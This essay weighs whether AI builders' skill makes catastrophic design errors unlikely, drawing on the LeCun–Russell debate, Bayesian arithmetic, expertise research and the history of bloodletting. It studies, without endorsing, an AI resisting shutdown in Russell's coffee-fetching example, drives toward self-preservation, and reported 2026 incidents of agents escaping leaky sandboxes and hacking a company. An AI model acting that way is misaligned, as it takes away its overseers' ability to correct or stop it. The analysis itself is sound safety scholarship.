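# Is developers' competence good evidence against catastrophic AI design errors?

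## The argument that capable builders would not make a catastrophic mistake

According to the competence argument, people skilled enough to build a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system are unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake in designing it, meaning a mistake that does very great harm and that nobody can undo. The argument concerns design errors, where a system does damage because of what its makers built or trained it to do, and not the misuse of a sound system by criminals or governments.

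AI researchers have disagreed for at least a decade about whether capable developers could make a catastrophic mistake. The best-known proponent of the competence argument is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta for years and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made a similar case to a wider public. Their most persistent critic has been Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. If skill protects against catastrophe, society can leave most of the problem to the engineers. Other fields in which highly trained people do dangerous work, especially medicine, have far longer records than AI and can help us check whether it does.

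### What LeCun and Pinker argue

Early in 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that robots could take over the world only through "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", together with no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the post in full. LeCun had marked it as not really serious, but Muehlhauser thought the joke was its closing proposal for a specialised AI whose only job is to destroy the rogue one. That reading seems right, since LeCun has repeated the engineering point seriously ever since.

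LeCun repeated this argument at length in 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece against fears of an accidental AI takeover. Russell, Bengio and others argued with them on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of adding new safeguards later. He thought Russell's worry made sense only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design such machines but "ridiculously stupid" about what to ask of them.

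Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, independently drew the same contrast and called the disaster scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require humans gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so idiotic" that they would put it in charge of everything before checking how it behaved. In his view, they also require an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter, yet too dim to understand what its makers meant.

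That last claim, about the machine's competence, is hard to reconcile with Pinker's argument a few pages earlier that goals are extraneous to intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, a machine could understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still pursue what they had actually trained it to pursue. This problem doesn't affect the claim about the builders, which has roughly the following steps.

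1. Only very skilled people can build an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Such a system would cause one by accident only if its builders made gross mistakes, such as leaving out safeguards, tests or any means of correction.
3. Very skilled people do not make gross mistakes of that kind.
4. So a catastrophe through a design error is very unlikely.

This argument has at least three versions, and LeCun and Pinker do not always mean the same one. In the skill version, builders are too capable to make the error at all, which LeCun's talk of stupidity suggests. In the testing version, builders may well get a design wrong but will find out before release. Pinker relies on this version when he describes AI as a technology that people develop incrementally, test before they implement it and keep adjusting. LeCun did too in 2023, when he told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that fearing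 a slightly faulty superintelligence was like expecting engineers to fill a new jet with passengers before any test flight.

The correction version of the argument accepts that some errors reach the public but holds that they are small and that people repair them. LeCun falls back on this position under pressure. "There will be mistakes, no doubt, as with any new technology", he wrote in the 2019 thread, but he denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat (one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) by accident. Such threats, he wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such." The correction version requires less of the builders than the other two versions do, since they need only notice trouble and respond, but it depends more on circumstances. The harm has to appear early and stay limited in the meantime, and the machine has to remain open to change.

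### How an AI system gets its objective

Whether a catastrophic design would require a gross mistake depends on how developers make these systems. They train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In a language model, the network takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for each possible next word. A program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

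A second round of training shapes how the model behaves. LeCun describes its common form in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the parameters shift so that good outputs score higher and bad ones lower. If the outputs are computer programs or mathematical proofs, a machine can check them.

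The score is the system's objective, which its developers train it to achieve. Training searches for behaviour with a high score. The calculation leaves out the behaviour's real worth to the people it affects, because nobody can write that down, so developers choose a score that they expect to rise and fall with it. The score is therefore a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its builders and users intend, and most of the difficulty comes from the difference between the score and real worth.

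Developers may make a design error by choosing a score that rises while the real value it is meant to track falls, or one that matches that value in every situation they tried but not in others. LeCun and Manyika discuss an ordinary case of the latter, in which a model that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid" on unusual questions because no training set covers every question. The error can also be in the barriers that limit what the model can reach or in the means of stopping it. Few of these errors are as easy to see as missing brakes on a car. A badly chosen score, for example, still produces a rising curve on a chart and, for a while, a product that works.

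When LeCun promises safety, he means future systems with a design he describes as very different from that of today's language models. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he told an audience in July 2025 that these systems will have explicit objectives and guardrails which they must obey "by construction". He added that choosing the objectives and guardrails so that the system does nothing dangerous is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it feasible. His reassurance is therefore limited to an architecture that the leading companies are not selling, and it leaves open the step at which Russell expects the mistake.

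### Russell's reply, and the case of Facebook

Russell's central point is that a wrong objective does harm even when the machine has no malice and its makers aren't stupid. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he explains that if a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this, and one of them may be something people care about. For example, suppose a news feed can vary in how often readers click, how accurate the posts are and how angry readers become, but its objective counts only clicks. An optimiser will then give up any amount of accuracy for one more click. To prevent this, the builders must think of every variable that matters, which is much harder than remembering to fit brakes to a car.

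In the 2019 debate Russell gave a starker example: an agent whose only reward, r, comes from fetching coffee. There is some probability p that a nearby human will switch the agent off before it fetches the coffee, and the agent has a button that disables the human. Its expected reward is (1 − p)r if it leaves the human alone and r if it presses the button. Pressing is better by pr, which is positive for any p above zero, so an agent that simply maximises reward will press the button, even though nothing in the example gives it fear or a wish to dominate.

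LeCun and Zador disputed the relevance of the arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself. If pressing the button carries a penalty c, the agent presses it only if pr is larger than c. Zador expected the penalty to come from human retaliation, and LeCun expected builders to include it through "simple terms in the objective". They are plainly right about this one button, and a builder who had read the example and left out the penalty would deserve LeCun's description. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that commercial pressure pushes firms to sell systems before getting them right. The disagreement is therefore about premise 2. LeCun pictures the catastrophic error as an omission that any competent engineer would notice, whereas Russell pictures it as one item missing from a list that nobody can complete, so he wants machines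 that remain uncertain about what people value and leave alone whatever they are unsure of.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who agreed more with LeCun, asked why anyone would build machines out of line with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, and one of his examples was social media systems that select content to maximise clicks. LeCun, then working at Facebook, answered that his company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, and that it had taken steps against clickbait. Russell wrote "QED", arguing that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong. He added that the company had given this objective to a platform that was not especially intelligent but was very powerful, since billions of users spent hours on it daily.

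LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that people correct bad side effects when they emerge. He then listed points he hoped both sides could accept, including that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision.

Both men are partly right. Facebook employed some of the ablest people in the field, and they chose an objective that they later had to abandon, so the skill version fails as a general rule. LeCun's own list supports this conclusion, since builders who cannot predict an objective's consequences cannot rely on talent to pick a safe one. The correction version holds up better because Facebook did change course, though slowly. By LeCun's own dates, the company still used time spent in the app as a criterion after it had dropped clicks, and then had to drop that too, so at least one replacement was also unsatisfactory.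 Facebook could make these changes only because its ranking software had no means of resisting them. The coffee example describes a machine that gains by preventing people from interfering with it. If a very capable system behaved like that, it would take away its builders' ability to change it, which the correction version depends on.

LeCun suggested that the two of them disagreed about the risk of inadvertently producing systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, with objectives both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bengio worried that there would be little warning in which to react, because as tools and organisations grow more powerful, they can more easily exploit flaws in their objectives, and each flaw does more harm. Russell also disputed the claim that existential threats need deliberate design, citing climate change as a counterexample. Whether climate change is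 existential is debatable, but LeCun had already written in the same thread that societies correct misaligned corporations and governments through law, and that when this fails, it is a more immediate existential threat than AI. That partly concedes Russell's point, because nobody designs those failures on purpose.

### How small a risk is small enough

Bengio wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can solve the alignment problem, while Russell was not satisfied with taking such a risk. The figure was Bengio's illustration, and neither LeCun nor Zador had given it, but it shows how two people can share an estimate and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and few industries could operate with that level of risk. An argument that catastrophe is "very unlikely"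 may therefore be sound and still not show that the risk is acceptable.

Different tolerances for risk are not enough to explain the dispute in 2026, however, because the two sides' estimates of the risk are now far apart. In the 2025 discussion, LeCun said that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next airliner was to blow up. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote a widely read forecast of AI disaster, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

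### Who still makes the argument

In the summer of 2026 AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and in July OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither LeCun nor Pinker has changed position since. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and attributed them to poor oversight and poor system design. On 12 October he told a press event in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that progress comes too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear overnight. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, were already warning of the danger by 2023, which leaves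 him the only one of the three without deep concern.

Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", though he called the dangers of AI real in the subtitle. In his November essay, he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and defends the scepticism of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Four days after the essay appeared, he made the same case on a podcast, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

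The case for calm depends more on the builders now than it did in 2019, when Pinker and LeCun could also argue that dangerous AI was a long way off. Pinker wrote then that existing systems were nowhere near general intelligence. LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and he told Bengio that, without even the beginnings of a design, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." Since then, companies have deployed agents that work on their own for long stretches. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) lists doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far AI would improve, each of which later models overtook. A poor record in forecasting capabilities does not refute a claim about engineers' care, but it does remove the reassurance that dangerous AI is far off. LeCun still relies partly on that reassurance, and in Seoul he maintained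 that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity.

Critics have also challenged premise 3 directly by pointing to engineers whose skill did not save them. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a 2025 essay, cites Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a working rocket car, rocket train and rocket plane by 1929. One of his experimental engines exploded the next year and killed him, and his apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions. This is a fair reply to the skill version of the argument, though a single case doesn't show how often such accidents happen. It also illustrates the correction version, since rocket engineers did learn from the explosion, but the lesson came too late for Valier and was useful only because his apprentice survived to apply it.

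LeCun's response to the events of 2026 is hard to reconcile with premise 3. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them. They were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which developers run untrusted software, "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed", and he said many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. In the conversation with Manyika, he says he has watched amazing-looking ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories without anyone challenging or checking them. He may well be right about both problems, but these firms build the world's most capable systems, and in 2019 he was confident because he thought people able to do that would not be careless about safeguards.

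## What a record of competence can show about future errors

Developers' skill is evidence that a system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often catastrophically flawed designs come from capable people, compared with how often sound designs do. If the two rates are nearly the same, learning that a team is brilliant should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

### How far skill lowers the estimate

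Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this comparison into a number. Write F for "the design has a catastrophic flaw" and C for "the builders are capable by every visible sign". The rule is then

P(F | C) = P(C | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(C | F) × P(F) + P(C | no F) × P(no F)]

where P(F) is the estimate before anyone considers the builders, P(C | F) is the share of flawed designs that have capable builders, and P(F | C) is the revised estimate.

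Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of a catastrophic flaw before we consider who built it, and 95% of sound designs have capable builders. Suppose too that the flaw is subtle, like a variable missing from the objective in Russell's account, so that 85% of flawed designs also have capable builders. Then 17% of all designs are flawed and have capable builders (0.85 × 0.20), and 76% are sound and have capable builders (0.95 × 0.80). If we know the builders are capable, the chance of a flaw is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.76), or about 18%, which is less than two percentage points below the original 20%.

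The result changes if the flaw resembles LeCun's car without brakes. People who make a mistake like that usually look incompetent in other ways, so perhaps only 30% of flawed designs have builders who seem capable. The same calculation then gives 0.06 ÷ 0.82, or about 7%, so the builders' apparent skill lowers the estimated risk by almost two-thirds.

Statisticians summarise the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the design has a flaw. The ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or 0.89, for the subtle flaw and 0.32 for the gross one. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimated probability of a flaw unchanged, and a ratio near zero reduces it almost to zero. Evidence of competence would lower a 20% estimate to 1% only if fewer than 4 in 100 flawed designs had capable-looking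 builders, and to the 0.1% that Bengio mentioned only if fewer than 4 in 1,000 did. LeCun and Russell's dispute over premise 2 is in effect about the size of this ratio.

The argument's first premise is that only very skilled people can build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, every such system has very skilled builders, whether it is sound or flawed. The percentages of sound and flawed systems with very skilled builders are then both close to 100, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and observing skill leaves the estimate about where it was. LeCun could fairly answer that the skill belongs in the starting estimate, and that 20% is far too high for a field with no unskilled members. To support that answer, he would need a record of how often very skilled people build serious flaws into powerful and unfamiliar things.

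A clean record has to be very long to rule out a small risk of catastrophe. If each release carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, a company would still get through 100 releases unharmed about 5% of the time. So 100 safe releases cannot rule out a risk just below 3% per release at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, n safe trials rule out only risks above 3/n, so it takes about three million of them to show that a risk is below one in a million. Airliners, to which LeCun compares AI, have a record that long because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. AI companies have released far fewer than three million systems, and each new one differs from the last in the most important respect, how much it can do.

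### Errors made and errors missed

A project's safety depends on how many mistakes its builders make and how many of those someone catches in time. The skill version of the competence argument is about making few mistakes, while the testing and correction versions are about catching them. Arithmetically, catching mistakes does more for safety than making fewer of them.

A project with 100 design decisions, each with a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, will contain two serious errors on average (again, the figures are only illustrative). If the checks catch 95% of them, 0.1 remain. If the checks catch only 20%, 1.6 remain. A better team that makes half as many errors but has the same poor checks would leave 0.8, eight times as many as the ordinary team leaves with good checks.

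| Error rate per decision | Share of errors caught | Expected errors left | Chance that at least one is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 95% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6 | about 80% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8 | about 55% |

The last column assumes that the decisions are independent, and it matters most when a single error could be catastrophic. To match the effect of good checks through skill alone, the builders would have to cut their error rate from 2% to 0.125%, or one wrong decision in 800.

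This arithmetic still overstates the benefit of skill, because it treats all errors as equally easy to catch. The mistakes that skill prevents most reliably are often the ones that somebody would have caught anyway. Suppose that one of the ordinary team's two errors is obvious, with a 95% chance that somebody catches it, and the other is subtle, with a 20% chance. On average, 0.05 obvious errors and 0.8 subtle ones get through, for a total of 0.85. A brilliant team that never makes the obvious error has half the error rate and looks much more competent, but the average number of errors that get through falls only from 0.85 to 0.8.

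Skill still helps, since good engineers also design better checks. But the question is now whether developers would discover a subtle error through their work, rather than how clever they are.

### Several capable firms that make the same mistake

Several very able firms are building similar AI systems, so safety may not depend on any single company noticing a catastrophic flaw in the approach. How much reassurance this gives depends on whether the firms fail independently.

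Suppose three firms each examine a design, and each misses 20% of catastrophic flaws. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the design had a 20% chance of containing such a flaw before review, and no firm raises false alarms, one firm's approval lowers that chance to about 5%, and approval by all three lowers it to 0.2%.

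Now suppose that the firms use the same methods and assumptions, and that 15% of flaws are invisible to anyone who works that way. Each firm still misses 20% of flaws overall, so each looks as competent as before. But all three now miss the same flaw about 15% of the time, and their joint approval lowers the chance of a flaw only to 3.6%, barely better than one firm's approval would. Adding more firms of the same kind would not get the joint miss rate below 15%. Adding an outsider who used different methods and did not share the blind spot would lower it to about 10.5%, even if that outsider caught only 30% of flaws.

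Many things could lead AI developers to make correlated errors, which are errors that several experts share because they work alike. The leading companies train similar networks on similar text, shape them with similar ratings and publish in the same places. Employees also move between them. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had previously worked at OpenAI. Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot is. The 15% above is an assumption, and a real figure would be hard to obtain because a flaw that every firm misses does not appear in any firm's statistics.

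Agreement can also make people more confident than it should. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein noted that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, whatever its quality, so redundant and flimsy evidence tends to produce overconfident judgments. They were writing about individual judgment, but a manager who hears the same assurance from five engineers with the same training is in a similar position. Kahneman and Klein also describe how organisations gradually suppress doubts and objections after committing to a major plan. Agreement among five engineers on one team may therefore be weaker evidence than five independent opinions, even if the engineers began with different views.

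### When experts' judgment deserves trust

Psychologists long disagreed about whether experts have good judgment. Some researchers studied chess masters and fire commanders and were impressed by their judgment. Others compared clinical psychologists' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did better. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied but had paid too little attention to the tasks. In his theory, competence requires knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, sound strategies and a task with suitable characteristics, so an able and well-trained person may still judge badly if the task is unsuitable.

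Shanteau based this on a review of earlier studies, and Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists. Experienced people did well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, physicists, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. They did poorly as stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The psychiatrists were probably no less intelligent than the livestock judges. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

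Kahneman and Klein came from opposing traditions. Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues to what is happening or about to happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test did. People who forecast politics years ahead meet neither. In Philip Tetlock's long study of such forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein cite, highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

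Their article is a review by two authorities and reports no new experiment, and they say that others had anticipated many of its conclusions. The best-supported part is the comparison of human judges with formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. An analysis of 136 studies found the formulas better in 63, the humans better in 8 and little difference in the other 65. The evidence on fire commanders is weaker, because it comes largely from interviews and observation, and colleagues' opinions often decide who counts as an expert. Still, the main conclusion is widely shared. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

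Feedback can also be plentiful and wrong. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century physician in New York who was famous for recognising typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. He was invariably right because he carried the infection from one mouth to the next on his hands, and every confirmed prediction made him more confident. Hogarth calls such conditions "wicked", and "kind" when feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly connected to the judgment that produced it.

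Hogarth and colleagues build on the typhoid anecdote with a precise classification, which compares the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. Their running example is a manager who hires people by a test score. If the manager hires only those who score above 10, there are no data on how the others would have performed, and more experience with successful applicants will not supply them. Additional cases average out random noise but do not correct a systematic mismatch between the two settings.

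Much of AI development is kind in this sense. A developer who changes a training method can often measure within days whether the model has improved at mathematics or programming, and can try again. Developers have no such practice with catastrophe. All their experience so far comes from systems that people could switch off, retrain or withdraw, while Russell worries about a system that people cannot correct. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the learning setting leaves out the cases that matter in the target setting, as it does for the manager who never sees a rejected applicant at work.

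They allow that a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer the pattern of change from what they have already seen, as they do with the seasons. LeCun's belief that progress comes gradually would therefore be reassuring if dangerous behaviour also grew gradually and appeared in weaker systems while people could still correct them. Gradual growth in ability is not enough on its own, because an otherwise ordinary improvement may make a system able to evade correction.

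One could fairly object that this research doesn't apply here, because Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition and engineers do not certify bridges by intuition. An early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrates the difference between intuition and calculation. They asked sophisticated statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample certain experiments needed. The statisticians answered by intuition and got it wrong, though they certainly knew how to calculate the answer. Kahneman and Tversky recommended that researchers do the calculation in future. The study is some evidence against premise 3, because highly skilled people made elementary mistakes in their own subject. But it also supports careful engineering, because the statisticians could have corrected those mistakes by calculating.

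No comparable calculation exists for a catastrophic flaw in a very capable AI system. Developers can test a model in many ways, but they must still rely partly on judgment to decide whether the tests resemble the situations that matter and whether a good result will hold for a stronger successor. Kahneman and Klein also warn against using an expert's confidence as a guide to accuracy, since intuitions feel the same to the expert whether or not they come from skill.

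### Whether skill at building AI extends to foreseeing its harms

Kahneman and Klein call the mixed record of physicians and auditors "fractionated expertise", and they believe it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The limits of an expert's skill are hard for others to see, and often for the expert too, so success at one task gives people unearned confidence about related tasks.

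Kahneman and Klein list engineers, along with weather forecasters, among those who tend to decline questions outside their competence. They suggest that people learn where their knowledge ends from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. A structural engineer, for example, knows when to call a chemical engineer. The competence argument would be stronger if AI developers similarly agreed on which specialist to call, but people in the field disagree about whether foreseeing catastrophic harm is a speciality.

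Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how much AI experts know about the subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but also some fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. About one in ten took part, 111 people in all. Of those who gave their occupation, two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were safety researchers.

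Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Russell's coffee-fetching agent is an example, so most of these experts were unfamiliar with the technical term for the central point of his 2019 debate with LeCun. Another 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% with the alignment problem, but only 2% with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the body shows that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

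People can have an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% of respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the standard textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data, although many of them do something close to this in their daily work. 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although far fewer knew the name of the theory that predicts this.

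In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Field also found that 35% thought "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". This belief was less common among people who knew the safety literature; 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight held it, compared with 41% of the rest.

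Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the data support that only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents' opinions also hardly changed when Field gave them a short passage to read, in some cases one by Russell. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but it would probably have had more effect if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism.

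The survey also had a 10% response rate, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. Fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, where the most powerful systems come from, and on average they were more inclined than the academics to think the risks overstated. The survey predates the escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026, which may have changed opinions. Still, it shows, at least for this sample, that someone can be an expert in machine learning and know little of the work on how it could go catastrophically wrong.

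Field cites a much larger survey, published in 2024 by the research group AI Impacts, whose respondents were less complacent than the competence argument would lead one to expect. The survey drew on thousands of researchers who had published AI papers, and roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

### Builders who warn and builders who reassure

If competence is a reason to trust developers, that should apply to the frightened ones as well as the calm ones. In November 2026, some of the most accomplished people in the field gave stronger public warnings than before.

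Paul Christiano helped invent the training method based on human ratings that shapes today's language models. He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026 and sits on its safety committee. On joining, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals while people were as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

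A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the danger over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. The two figures are consistent, since a yearly risk of about 21% adds up to an even chance over three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. The board member also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and he admitted that few share this view.

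Geoffrey Hinton's statement at the same event bears more directly on foresight. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he told the audience he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Pinker uses nearly the same sentence to reach the opposite conclusion. Few people have done more than Hinton to make modern AI possible, yet by his own account he did not see the problem for most of his career.

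Others with inside knowledge agree with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. When Coxon resigned, he accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but argues that people who use AI to oppress and kill are the greater danger. Bengio also gave a warning later in November, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

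LeCun has no such fear, and he is not the only sceptic of comparable standing. Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that letting it dominate public discussion is very harmful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and object to regarding it as something like a separate species. Severin Field's respondents divided in much the same way, between those who saw future AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people might not control.

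Jordan discounts some of the warnings because he thinks many of the young people at AI companies are naive, have never developed real products with proper discipline, and are surrounded by talk of doom. His concern deserves an answer because people who read the same essays and socialize together may make the same errors, so ten warnings from them are not ten independent opinions. But it has little force against Hinton, who is neither young nor new to the subject. It also weakens the competence argument, because if the staff of the leading companies are as undisciplined as Jordan describes, there is less reason to trust what they build.

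When equally reliable experts disagree, their opinions can cancel out under Bayes' rule. Suppose each expert would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where a catastrophic flaw exists and in 20% of cases where it does not. One alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by four and one reassurance divides them by four, so together they leave an initial estimate of 20% unchanged. Anyone who counts LeCun's calm as evidence must also count Hinton's alarm, and the sceptics' eminence then cannot make catastrophe "very unlikely". The idea of fractionated expertise might support giving extra weight to alignment specialists, which would favour the warnings, but many of these specialists chose the field because they were already worried.

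Research on expert judgment gives reason to be wary of both sides' numbers. A takeover within three years would be unprecedented, and predicting it is much more like the political forecasting Tetlock studied than like playing chess. Christiano's 10% and LeCun's near-zero are both guesses by very intelligent people. This uncertainty weakens the competence argument more than the case for precautions, because people can support precautions while accepting that nobody knows the risk, but the competence argument depends on knowing that the risk is small.

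Experts deserve more trust on matters they can observe directly, and on these the two sides sometimes agree more than they do in their forecasts. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. LeCun has also criticised the labs' cybersecurity. The two disagree completely about an AI takeover, but they agree that some of the world's most capable AI developers have been bad at securing what they build.

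## Harms doctors could not see in their own patients

The correction version of the competence argument depends on skilled people noticing when their work does harm. Doctors see the results of their work every day, yet generations of competent doctors continued practices that hurt their patients. One reason is that they had no comparison group of similar untreated patients. A doctor who treats every patient sees who recovers but can't tell which of them would have recovered without the treatment.

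### How a harmful remedy can look like a cure

Suppose a doctor treats 100 people for an illness from which 85 would recover without treatment, and the remedy kills five of those 85. The doctor sees 80 patients recover and 20 die. The doctor cannot tell from these figures that the remedy caused five of the deaths, because nobody observed what would have happened without it. Since most patients recover naturally, the remedy appears to work four times out of five.

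Two other effects make the remedy look better than it is. The first is regression to the mean. Symptoms rise and fall, and a more ordinary day usually follows an unusually bad one, with or without treatment. Because people tend to send for a doctor when they feel worst, many of the 80 survivors will feel better soon after the treatment. The second is selective memory. If the doctor blames 12 of the 20 deaths on old age or on families who called too late, and stops counting them, the remedy seems to have saved 80 of 88 patients, or 91%. That is higher than the 85% who would have survived without treatment, so an honest and observant doctor could easily come to believe that the remedy works.

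### Why physicians bled their patients

The most learned doctors supported bloodletting for some two thousand years. Hippocrates, Galen, Avicenna and Maimonides all recommended it. According to *Once upon a time, inflammation*, the 16th-century French royal surgeon Ambroise Paré bled one young man 27 times in four days, and wrote about it so that young surgeons would be less timid. Guy Patin, a 17th-century dean of the Paris medical school, said that no remedy in the world worked so many miracles. He plainly believed it, since he had bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy, his son twenty times for a fever and himself seven times.

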